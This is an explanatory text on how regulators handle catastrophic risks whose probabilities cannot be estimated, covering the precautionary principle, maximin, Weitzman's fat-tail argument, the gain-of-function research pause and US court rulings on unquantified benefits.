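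Testing experts matters because few score well. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies and found that only 87 of 320 experts met a conventional standard of statistical accuracy. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert did. Reputation is a poor substitute, since experts' ratings of one another do not match their test scores. But the method needs test questions that closely resemble the real ones, and these are hard to find for estimates of AI catastrophe. It may also fail when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

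### Objections to publishing a guess

People may trust a number more than the evidence behind it warrants. Farber's example is the set of dollar values the Justice Department used for preventing a rape in prison. They imply that a person would accept an extra 1-in-100 chance each year of being raped in return for about $4,000 more pay, and he sees no particular reason to trust that. Coates, a Harvard law professor, argues that the effects of financial rules can be no more than "guesstimated", and that court review of the figures would hide officials' discretion more than restrain it. Weak studies can also affect legislation. Parker (2020), in *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement*, reports that the House of Representatives explicitly relied on studies he calls bogus to justify deregulatory bills. The charge of false precision came up again in 2026, in a dispute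 over the health benefits of air rules.

Leaving a figure out does not avoid this danger, because someone else may treat the missing figure as zero. In a study of 136 rules, the economist Robert Hahn did this for dozens of them, including requirements for double hulls on oil tankers and limits on toxic pollutants in drinking water. He argued that any other figure would be arbitrary and that using zero gives agencies an incentive to produce better information. Masur and Posner reply that zero is more arbitrary than an experienced official's guess, and that the incentive is useless when the information is impossible or too expensive to get.

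A published guess may also anchor later debate, meaning that people stay too close to the first figure they hear. In an experiment reported in a 1974 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent among those who saw 10, and 45 percent among those who saw 65. A regulator's guess may have a stronger effect because, unlike the number on the wheel, it is relevant to the question. An agency can reduce anchoring by collecting independent estimates before anyone sees the official one, as structured expert judgement allows.

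The most serious objection to rough estimates is that an agency can choose the one that suits it. At the end of the Obama administration, the official estimate of the social cost of carbon was about $50 a tonne. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7, and the EPA raised it to $190 in 2023 under President Biden. Researchers' choices can distort figures too. Viscusi's *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* found much more bias in the estimates that studies present as their best than in the full set they report.

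People can challenge officials' guesses only if officials state them. Critics of the $1 to $7 figure could see that it excluded damage outside the United States and relied on higher discount rates, and they could recalculate it. Masur and Posner suggest that the employment commission could have guessed that a worker would pay $1,000 for an adjustment under the disability rule. Employers could then have produced surveys showing that workers valued it at only $50 or $100, and the commission would have had to concede that the rule failed. Employers could not have refuted the commission's actual statement that the rule would reduce stigma and humiliation.

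An explicit guess can also show that an agency's argument is weaker than it seems. The EPA's 2012 rule on mercury from power plants cost $9.6 billion a year. Most of its benefits came from reducing other pollutants. The EPA listed many benefits of reducing mercury itself but monetized only the effect on children's intelligence, at about $5 million. Masur and Posner offer a guess about heart disease. If mercury gives each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1-in-50,000 chance of a fatal heart attack each year, reducing that risk by 2 percent would prevent about seven deaths a year, worth about $50 million. That is ten times the EPA's figure but only about 0.5 percent of the rule's cost. For heart disease alone to justify the rule, the true risk would have to be almost 200 times the assumed one.

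Legal Planet points out that analysis takes staff time and money away from other rules, and that delay does harm when a rule would bring large net benefits. One reason to start with a rough guess is that it takes less time than a study. But critics need evidence to challenge the guess, and for events without precedent they may have no more than the agency does.

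## Precaution and worst-case decision rules

When there is little evidence about a possible catastrophe, officials can choose between policies by comparing their worst outcomes instead of their average ones. This idea underlies the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established how likely it is. Some of these rules are little more than common sense, while others would stop a technology altogether.

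### Three versions of the principle

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a lack of certainty is only ruled out as a reason to wait. Governments endorsed this version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The commitment does not oblige anyone to act, and the words "cost-effective" leave room for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls the weak versions unobjectionable, since people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire.

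The burden-shifting version of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. A meeting of environmentalists adopted this version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration and did not limit it to serious or irreversible harm. The United Nations adopted the stricter, prohibitory version in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, declaring that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

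Sunstein treats the burden-shifting and prohibitory versions as a single strong version, but they affect a company differently. Suppose engineers suspect, but cannot show, that a new van battery catches fire. Under the weak version, the regulator may require a cut-off now. If the burden of proof shifts to the manufacturer, it may sell the battery once its tests meet a set standard. Under the prohibitory version, it may not sell the battery until engineers fully understand the danger, even if the tests are reassuring.

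A burden-shifting rule can still amount to a ban if the standard of proof is high enough. If *n* people use a product for a year and none dies, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk of death is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a battery kills fewer than 1 in 100,000 riders a year would therefore take about 300,000 person-years without a death. A million riders would reach that total in under four months, but the manufacturer has no riders until the regulator approves the battery. Nobody can compile such a record for a disaster that could happen only once, so the regulator must either accept indirect evidence or refuse permission.

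### The European Commission's conditions

European treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. In a communication of February 2000, the European Commission explained how it meant to apply the principle to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. It called the decision whether to act "eminently political", but said that the choice of measures has to follow the ordinary rules of risk management.

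Officials should first identify a possible harm and commission as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, including an account of what scientists do not know. Precaution applies only if the evidence is too thin or inconclusive to determine the risk. The concern may come from a minority of scientists, provided they are credible and reputable. Political leaders then decide how much risk society should accept. They may regulate, fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

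If they do regulate, the Commission set several conditions:

- The measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive alternatives, though a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
- It must treat comparable cases alike, and be similar in scope to measures in equivalent areas where the science is complete.
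- Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They should include an economic analysis where that is feasible, but protecting health carries more weight than economic considerations.
- They must keep research going and revise the measure in the light of the results. It has no fixed expiry date, because its review depends on scientific progress.

The Commission would shift the burden of proof only case by case. Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must already show that their products are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers must show that there is a danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the communication.

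In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because scientists suspected, but had not proved, that cattle with BSE (mad cow disease) could give people a fatal brain disease. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, holding that institutions need not wait until "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent" before acting. The ban was severe, but officials could relax it as Britain changed how it slaughtered and traced cattle and as scientists learned more, and exports resumed under strict conditions in 1999.

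The Commission also warned against confusing precaution with the caution that scientists build into their estimates. Toxicologists, for example, set an acceptable daily dose well below the one that harmed laboratory animals. If analysts make three such assumptions and each overstates the risk tenfold, their estimate is a thousand times too high. The Commission accepted that stacking worst-case assumptions exaggerates a risk, but valued the assurance that the risk would not be underestimated. Political leaders need to know when an estimate already includes a margin of safety, or they will add a second one without realizing it.

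Proportionality is the hardest condition to apply, because officials must match a measure to a risk that they have just said they cannot determine. Garnett and Parsons, in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, analysed European cases by the severity of the potential harm, the standard of evidence and the nature of the response. An agency could at least explain its choice in those terms, for instance by saying that it accepts weaker evidence because the harm would be irreversible, and has chosen a temporary limit because the evidence is weak.

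### Risks on every side

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Extensive testing protects patients from dangerous medicines, but it also keeps effective ones from patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

His most detailed example is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which the Clinton administration wanted to cut from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit would cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. Spending that much can itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. The estimates that Sunstein cites run from one death for every $7 million of regulatory expense to one for every $50 million, so the rule could cause between 4 and 29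 deaths a year. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would push people towards private wells with more arsenic in them. A requirement to avoid all possible serious harm would therefore rule out both limits.

Sunstein stresses that the link between expensive regulation and deaths is disputed, but his argument holds even if the link is only possible. He thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear new hazards more than familiar ones, and losses more than missed gains.

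This is a good objection to the prohibitory version, applied literally. It does not affect the Rio wording, and the Commission's version avoids it by requiring officials to consider the harms of both acting and not acting. But officials then need another way to choose between the two. Sunstein himself suggested revising the principle so that officials pay careful attention to low-probability catastrophes while still weighing the risks on each side. The risks in his examples are often unequal. Four to 29 extra deaths a year would be a serious but limited harm, while a pandemic could kill millions. Officials who cannot estimate probabilities may still be able to tell which side has the worse worst case.

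### Maximin

Maximin turns that comparison into a decision rule by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that a rule would reduce the gains from a technology but make a possible disaster far less harmful, with these results in millions of dollars:

| | If the danger is not real | If the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | +100 | −10,000 |
| Rule | +60 | −100 |

The worst outcome is −10,000 without the rule and −100 with it, so maximin picks the rule, whatever the probability that the danger is real. Expected value depends on that probability, *p*:

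- No rule: 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 100 − 10,100*p*
- Rule: 60 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 60 − 160*p*

The rule has the higher expected value when 9,940*p* is more than 40, or equivalently when *p* is above about 0.4 percent. At 1 percent, expected value and maximin both favour the rule. At one in a million, a regulator who follows maximin gives up about $40 million to avoid an expected loss of about $10,000.

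Maximin can also be too lax. Most safety measures make a disaster less likely but not impossible. Suppose a different rule costs $40 million and halves the chance of the $10 billion loss. Its worst outcome is the disaster plus the cost of the rule, or −$10,040 million, which is slightly worse than the disaster alone. Maximin therefore rejects the rule at every probability, although the rule has a higher expected value than no rule whenever *p* is above about 0.8 percent. Maximin supports precaution only when a measure removes or shrinks the worst outcome.

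As a compromise, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. With the figures in the table, anyone who gives the worst outcome a weight of more than 0.4 percent would choose the rule. When there are only two outcomes, the weight is used in the calculation just as a probability would be, but it expresses how cautious officials want to be, so they can choose it without claiming to know how likely the disaster is.

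### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that "one can hardly accept". In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle from these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, few people would risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable horror could determine policy.

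That last condition requires a judgment about likelihood because, as Sunstein notes, people who dismiss an outcome as unrealistic have assigned it at least a rough probability. In the table, the rule is worth adopting only if *p* is above 0.4 percent, so a regulator who treated any probability above one in a million as realistic would often adopt rules that lose money on average.

Sunstein also has a more practical objection to the condition that people care little about what they give up. When that condition holds, maximin gives trivial advice, such as paying $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, but real precautions are usually expensive. He imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. Eliminating even one of the catastrophes might use up the money for dealing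 with all the others. He rejects the economists' standard objection that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, because it assumes the chooser has probabilities to work with.

Even so, he defends a narrower use of the rule. Sunstein, in *Averting Catastrophe*, argued in 2021 that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. His 2024 article on deep uncertainty gives fuller conditions. Maximin makes most sense when

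- the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other
- the possible gains from the two options do not differ hugely
- choosing the safer option does not lead to extremely large losses.

One of his examples fails this test. Allowing a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should accept the risk. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary, when a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more evidence would be imprudent. He lists AI as a possible case, and the law professor Matthew Tokson has made a maximin argument for AI rules.

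Sunstein describes his approach as a crude form of cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. Officials need to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank. This makes his version much more defensible than plain maximin, which ignores the size of every outcome except the worst, but it also limits when the rule applies. If the safe option would sacrifice enormous gains, as it might with a very valuable technology, the second and third conditions fail, and he offers no simple rule for such cases.

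### Weitzman's fat tails

Worst cases can also dominate an ordinary cost-benefit analysis when a probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to largely determine the average. Men's heights have a thin tail, so a survey that leaves out everyone over seven feet will still get the average almost right. For some kinds of disaster, though, the estimated average loss would be far too low if it left out the few largest events.

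A hazard might have a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and smaller chances of causing losses of $10 billion, $100 billion and so on. The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. The table shows that sum for two assumptions about the largest possible loss. A loss of $100 trillion is somewhat less than a year of world output. A loss of $100 quadrillion is roughly the loss if everyone alive died, valued at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life.

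| Each tenfold larger loss is rarer by a factor of | Expected yearly loss if the worst case is $100 trillion | Expected yearly loss if it is $100 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $111 million | $111 million |
| 10 | $600 million | $900 million |
| 5 | $6.3 billion | $51.1 billion |

In the top row, the extreme losses add almost nothing. In the middle row, every size of loss adds the same $100 million. In the bottom row, each larger loss adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends mainly on where the analyst stops counting. Without a limit on losses, the totals in the lower two rows would be infinite.

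In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a result of this kind, known as the dismal theorem. He argued that we should expect fat tails when estimating events far outside our experience, because past data cannot settle how a system behaves at such extremes, and this uncertainty raises the forecast probability of extreme outcomes. From 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, he estimated a 5 percent chance, roughly, that warming would exceed 7°C. After allowing for methane from thawing soils and similar feedbacks, he put the chance of eventually passing 10°C at about 5 percent and of passing 20°C at about 1 percent. He called these figures "unbelievably crude".

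In Weitzman's theorem, losing a dollar of consumption does more harm the poorer people are. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version. Let *c* be consumption after a disaster, as a share of today's level. Near zero, the probability density of *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and the harm is proportional to *c*^(1 − *α*), where *α* is above 1. A lower *k* means a fatter tail, and a higher *α* means stronger aversion to risk. Each time consumption falls by a factor of ten, the contribution to expected harm is multiplied by 10^(*α* − *k* − 2). If *α* is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, each step adds a tenth as much as the last, so the total is finite. If *α* is 3.5 and *k* is 1, each step adds about three times as much as the last, so the total is infinite.

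A regulator cannot use an infinite expected loss, since it would justify spending almost anything. Weitzman avoided this problem by putting a finite value on the survival of civilization, like a value of a statistical life for humanity as a whole. The result depends heavily on that value, as the bottom row of the table shows, and nobody has a good way to set it. Multiplying $14.2 million by eight billion is at best a placeholder, because the $14.2 million figure reflects the value of reducing small risks to individuals and leaves out future generations.

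Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Fat tails are not enough, as the example with a finite total shows. The harm must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000, which is absurd. He also argued that evidence from past climates puts an upper bound on warming, and that the distribution of historical collapses in consumption does not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply.

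Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous expected harm would have no bearing on what a government should do. The decision depends on how much a measure changes the risk from extreme events. He suggests extending the analysis to rarer and rarer events to see whether the best policy changes. For a building code, planners might start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then try 1,000 and 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault settles at 100 metres, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, then 400, then 1,000 metres, the rarest earthquakes determine the decision, and more precise estimates for ordinary earthquakes will not help.

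Later tests did not settle the dispute over Weitzman's dismal theorem. Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for the theorem's effects in three climate models and found them in one, at low discount rates. They also analyzed published estimates and could not reject the theorem. Weitzman came to regard the infinite case as an unbelievable extreme, but his warning doesn't depend on it. Even a finite expected loss can change eightfold when analysts change the worst case, so an agency that reports a single expected loss should also say what worst case it assumed and why.

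### The pause on risky pathogen research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and these experiments could have made the viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air. Supporters said the work helped scientists recognize dangerous strains and develop vaccines. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. Earlier that year, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

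Estimates of the danger differed enormously. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each year of such work in one laboratory. Even at 0.01 percent, a pandemic that killed two million people would mean 200 expected deaths a year, or a loss of $2.8 billion if each death is valued at $14.2 million. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, calculated that an infection would escape his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years, which makes the expected harm practically zero.

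Maximin does not resolve this disagreement, because both choices have a worst outcome that could kill many millions. The worst outcome of the research is a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, and the worst outcome of stopping it is a natural pandemic that the research might have helped to contain. Sunstein's objection therefore applies fully here. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) faced a smaller version of this problem when it exempted some paused projects, including work on mice that scientists needed for testing MERS treatments.

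The pause did give officials time to commission an assessment. NIH awarded the $1.1 million contract to the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) describes an eight-month study in three parts: a quantitative analysis of accidents, a partly quantitative analysis of theft and malicious use, and an assessment of benefits.

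The team compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not estimate the absolute risk of either. The expected deaths from accidents equal the chance of an escape, times the chance that the virus then spreads widely, times the number of people it would kill. If an altered strain is twice as likely to spread and would kill five times as many people, its expected deaths are ten times as high, whatever the chance of an escape, because that chance is the same for both strains. This comparison was a sensible use of the available evidence, and it can identify the most worrying experiments. But it cannot show whether an experiment is worth its risk, because a tenfold increase could mean going from 0.001 expected deaths a year to 0.01, or from 100 to 1,000.

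The team lacked basic data about laboratory accidents, such as how often workers make particular mistakes. Researchers could collect such data, so this part of the problem was a lack of measurement rather than deep uncertainty, but the gaps remained in 2017. The European Commission's condition that research must continue during a precautionary measure would have been useful here, because three years was long enough to fill some of the gaps. The risk of malicious use was harder to quantify because it depends on people who adapt, and the benefits of basic research depend on discoveries nobody can foresee.

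The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB 2016) then had to make recommendations without an absolute estimate of the risk. Drawing on the assessment and a separate ethical analysis, it concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits did not justify their risks. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of individual projects. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The government had moved from a temporary prohibition to something closer to a burden-shifting rule, under which a risky project had to be shown to be justified before it could be funded.

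In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump blamed the previous administration for insufficient oversight and warned that unrestricted research could cause widespread deaths. The order set a policy of ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas in 2014 officials had paused funding while they worked out a policy.

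The replacement arrived more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that poses the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits" (ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Before work begins, everyone involved in a project must attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous research. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy looks at the possible consequences of the research. This approach is better suited to unfamiliar threats, though it gives reviewers more to judge. The policy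 does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

The policy's degree of precaution will depend on how reviewers interpret the phrase about benefits. If they take it seriously, they will weigh risks against benefits much as their predecessors did after 2017. If they treat any increase in danger as disqualifying, the policy will effectively ban federally funded research, while laboratories with private or foreign money may continue. To decide whether benefits are commensurate with a risk, reviewers still need the accident data that Gryphon lacked.

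## What courts accept from an agency that cannot count the benefits

An agency that relies on a breakeven threshold, a qualitative factor, a rough guess or a worst case may have to defend that choice in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American judges must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Agencies have won such cases without quantifying a rule's main benefit, and have lost them after publishing an economic analysis. The outcome has depended mostly on what the statute behind the rule required and how the agency explained the missing numbers.

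### Reasons instead of sums

In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Judges check whether the agency overlooked an important part of the problem, contradicted itself or ignored evidence. They leave the calculation to the agency, because Congress gave it the decision and its staff know far more about batteries or reactors than a judge does. If a manufacturer challenged the van rule, the court would ask whether the Department of Transportation had given a sensible reason for thinking that sparing families' grief is worth $18 million a year, rather than decide for itself whether it is.

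The agency must have given that reason when it adopted the rule. Government lawyers cannot defend the rule with a better argument they think of later.

Courts also do not enforce the presidential orders on cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein points out in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that judges have no authority to review the analyses those orders require. A challenger must therefore point to a statute that makes costs relevant or to a flaw in the reasoning the agency relied on.

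### What the statute asks for

Some statutes bar agencies from considering cost. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits for common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that those words do not let the agency consider cost. In 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under President Trump, the agency asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down that limit, partly because it had been set without considering costs. The judges found no merit in the argument and left the limit in place (*Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026, on FindLaw).

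Broader wording can require an agency to consider cost. The same act tells the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. In *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the phrase requires "at least some attention to cost", and that cost includes any disadvantage, such as harm that a regulation does to health. He compared the EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without considering the price because he plans to think about cost when he chooses the sound system. But the majority let the agency decide how to account for cost, and did not require it to give every effect a monetary value.

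The EPA might have won with different reasoning. Its impact analysis for the 2012 mercury rule estimated annual costs of $9.6 billion and quantified benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from reducing other pollutants. But the EPA had said this analysis played no part in its finding, so the majority refused to consider it. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the agency had repeatedly considered costs later, when it set the limits.

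Statutes require financial regulators to consider economic effects but don't explicitly require them to quantify those effects. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must consider whether a rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) must "consider the costs and benefits" in light of five factors, including protection of the public. Appeals judges have held that neither duty always requires quantification, because Congress has plainly asked for it in other statutes when it wanted it. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a similar point from the Supreme Court in its brief in *DTCC v CFTC*. The Court said in 1981 that Congress uses "specific language" when it wants an agency to weigh costs against benefits.

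### Four questions about a missing number

Once costs and benefits are relevant, judges have to decide whether an agency dealt with a missing number reasonably. No court has adopted a formal test, but four questions account for most of the results:

- Did the agency explain why it could not quantify the effect?
- Did it use the data it had?
- Did it answer people who proposed ways of quantifying the effect?
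- Did it say why the benefit justifies the cost?

The CFTC explained its rule well in 2012, when it required more of the investment funds that trade derivatives to register and file reports. Industry groups complained that it had not quantified how much the data would be worth in preventing a future financial crisis. In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Judge Sentelle (2013) replied for the D.C. Circuit that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The CFTC had discussed each of the five factors, examined what the SEC already required, and admitted that its data were limited, which was one of its reasons for requiring reports. Sentelle refused to impose a "catch-22" under which the agency would need the data before it could collect them. His reasoning helps any regulator whose rule is meant to reveal how large a poorly understood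 risk is.

Sometimes an agency may even treat an uncertain effect as zero, if it is open about the uncertainty. The NRC drew up a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel for licensing reactors. The original table had no figure for long-term storage of the most dangerous waste because, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted, the staff believed that someone would develop the technology to isolate it. Licensing boards had to assume that permanent storage would have no significant effect, according to the syllabus of *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). The environmental group that sued argued that the table's numbers hid the uncertainty behind this assumption (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

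The NRC won 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*). It helped that the NRC had estimated the risks cautiously and disclosed the scientific doubts. The unquantified effect in this case was a possible harm from reactors that the NRC wanted to be able to license, so deference to experts can protect an agency that plays down a risk as well as one that acts against it.

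The SEC lost in court in 2011 because it did not use data it had. Its rule required companies to include shareholders' own board candidates in their voting materials if those shareholders had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years. The SEC accepted that boards might spend heavily to defeat such candidates, but did not estimate how much. The Chamber of Commerce had told it that recent contests cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ginsburg (2011) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the SEC had neither estimated the cost nor claimed that it could not, and faulted it for failing to "hazard a guess". If 50 companies a year had faced a contest, those figures would have given an annual total of $40 million to $700 million, which is a wide range but more informative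 than no estimate.

To show the rule's benefits, the SEC also relied on two studies that the court found unpersuasive, and the agency dismissed others, including one in which companies did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers in the two years after dissidents won board seats. According to the lawyer Cydney Posner's *Say Farewell to Proxy Access* (2011), the challengers also argued that the SEC had expected many contests when it described the rule's benefits and fewer when it counted the costs.

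The CFTC won two years later, likely because the two agencies had failed to estimate different things. The SEC had left out an ordinary expense for which records existed, while the CFTC had left out the value of avoiding a crisis. A change of judges does not explain the different result, since two of the three judges sat on both panels. The same lawyer, Eugene Scalia, also argued for the challengers in both cases.

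In 2023 the SEC lost again, this time for ignoring suggestions. It had ordered companies to report their daily purchases of their own shares once a quarter and to explain them, so that investors could tell whether managers were buying because the shares were cheap or to increase their own bonuses. It said that many of the effects were impossible to quantify, and asked the public for data. The Chamber of Commerce and two other groups proposed three methods:

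- use databases of executive pay to see how often bonuses depend on earnings per share, which buybacks raise
- repeat a British study that counted how often buybacks had triggered a bonus
- study how investors respond in countries that require more frequent reports.

The SEC admitted that it had considered none of them. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), Judge Smith, writing for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, agreed that the SEC had no general duty to quantify. But he held that it could not ask for data, receive them, and still insist that quantification was impossible. Smith contrasted this with a 2021 Supreme Court case in which the Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly asked for data and received none. Agencies do not have to create data that do not exist. The court gave the SEC 30 days to correct the rule, and struck it down in December (*Chamber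 of Commerce v. SEC*, 2023).

Smith also found that the SEC had not shown why the rule was worth having, because it never established that improper buybacks were a real problem. The SEC replied that the mere possibility of improper buybacks left investors uncertain. In Smith's view, how much an uncertainty matters depends on the bad outcome's likelihood and severity. This sensible test lets an agency act against an unlikely disaster if the disaster is bad enough. It gives little help, however, to an agency that can describe the severity but has no defensible estimate of the probability.

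The Transportation Security Administration's pipeline and railway rule would do fairly well on these questions. The Colonial Pipeline attack shows that the threat is real, and the breakeven figures show what the agency has to believe about future attacks to justify the rule. Its main weakness is that the agency does not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent. If a commenter offered a method for estimating this, the agency would have to respond.

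### After Chevron

Under the 1984 Chevron doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency can no longer win just by showing that its view of whether "appropriate" includes cost is reasonable. Some agencies lost even under Chevron, as the EPA did in *Michigan*.

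Judges still defer to agencies on facts and predictions. In the 2026 case on fine particles, the D.C. Circuit judged the EPA's legal powers independently, but said it would give "an extreme degree of deference" to the agency's evaluation of scientific data. Courts must also respect a statute that expressly leaves a decision to an agency's judgement. Agencies must still explain their decisions. In June 2025 the Fifth Circuit struck down part of an EPA rule on fuel economy testing as "unreasonable and unreasonably explained", according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s 2024 Fuel Economy Testing Standards Vacated on Appeal* (2025).

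*Loper Bright and the Cost-Benefit State* (2025) argues that the end of Chevron should make the presidential orders on cost-benefit analysis much more effective. That will depend on how many statutes judges read as requiring agencies to balance costs and benefits. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas read a merger statute that way in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had expanded the form that merging companies file, raising the average completion time from 37 hours to about 105. It claimed the new form would help detect illegal mergers and save its staff work. The court struck down the rule because the FTC had not substantiated these benefits or shown that they reasonably outweighed the costs. The statute allowed the FTC to demand only "necessary and appropriate" information, so the court held that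 the rule exceeded the agency's powers as well as being arbitrary.

When a court treats the comparison as a limit on an agency's powers, the agency has a harder time claiming deference. The judge took this approach from a 2023 Fifth Circuit decision, so the end of Chevron did not produce it, but agencies now have fewer ways to resist it. The approach is also hard to reconcile with Sentelle's remark about a catch-22. A regulator cannot easily count the illegal mergers that the old form failed to reveal, although studies of past mergers might find some.

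Courts may soon have to consider an agency that stops quantifying a benefit it used to quantify. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier estimates had implied more confidence than the science supported. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) notes fierce criticism of the change but denies that the EPA now considers every cost of controlling emissions unjustifiable. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, thinks the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how (quoted in Bracewell, 2026).

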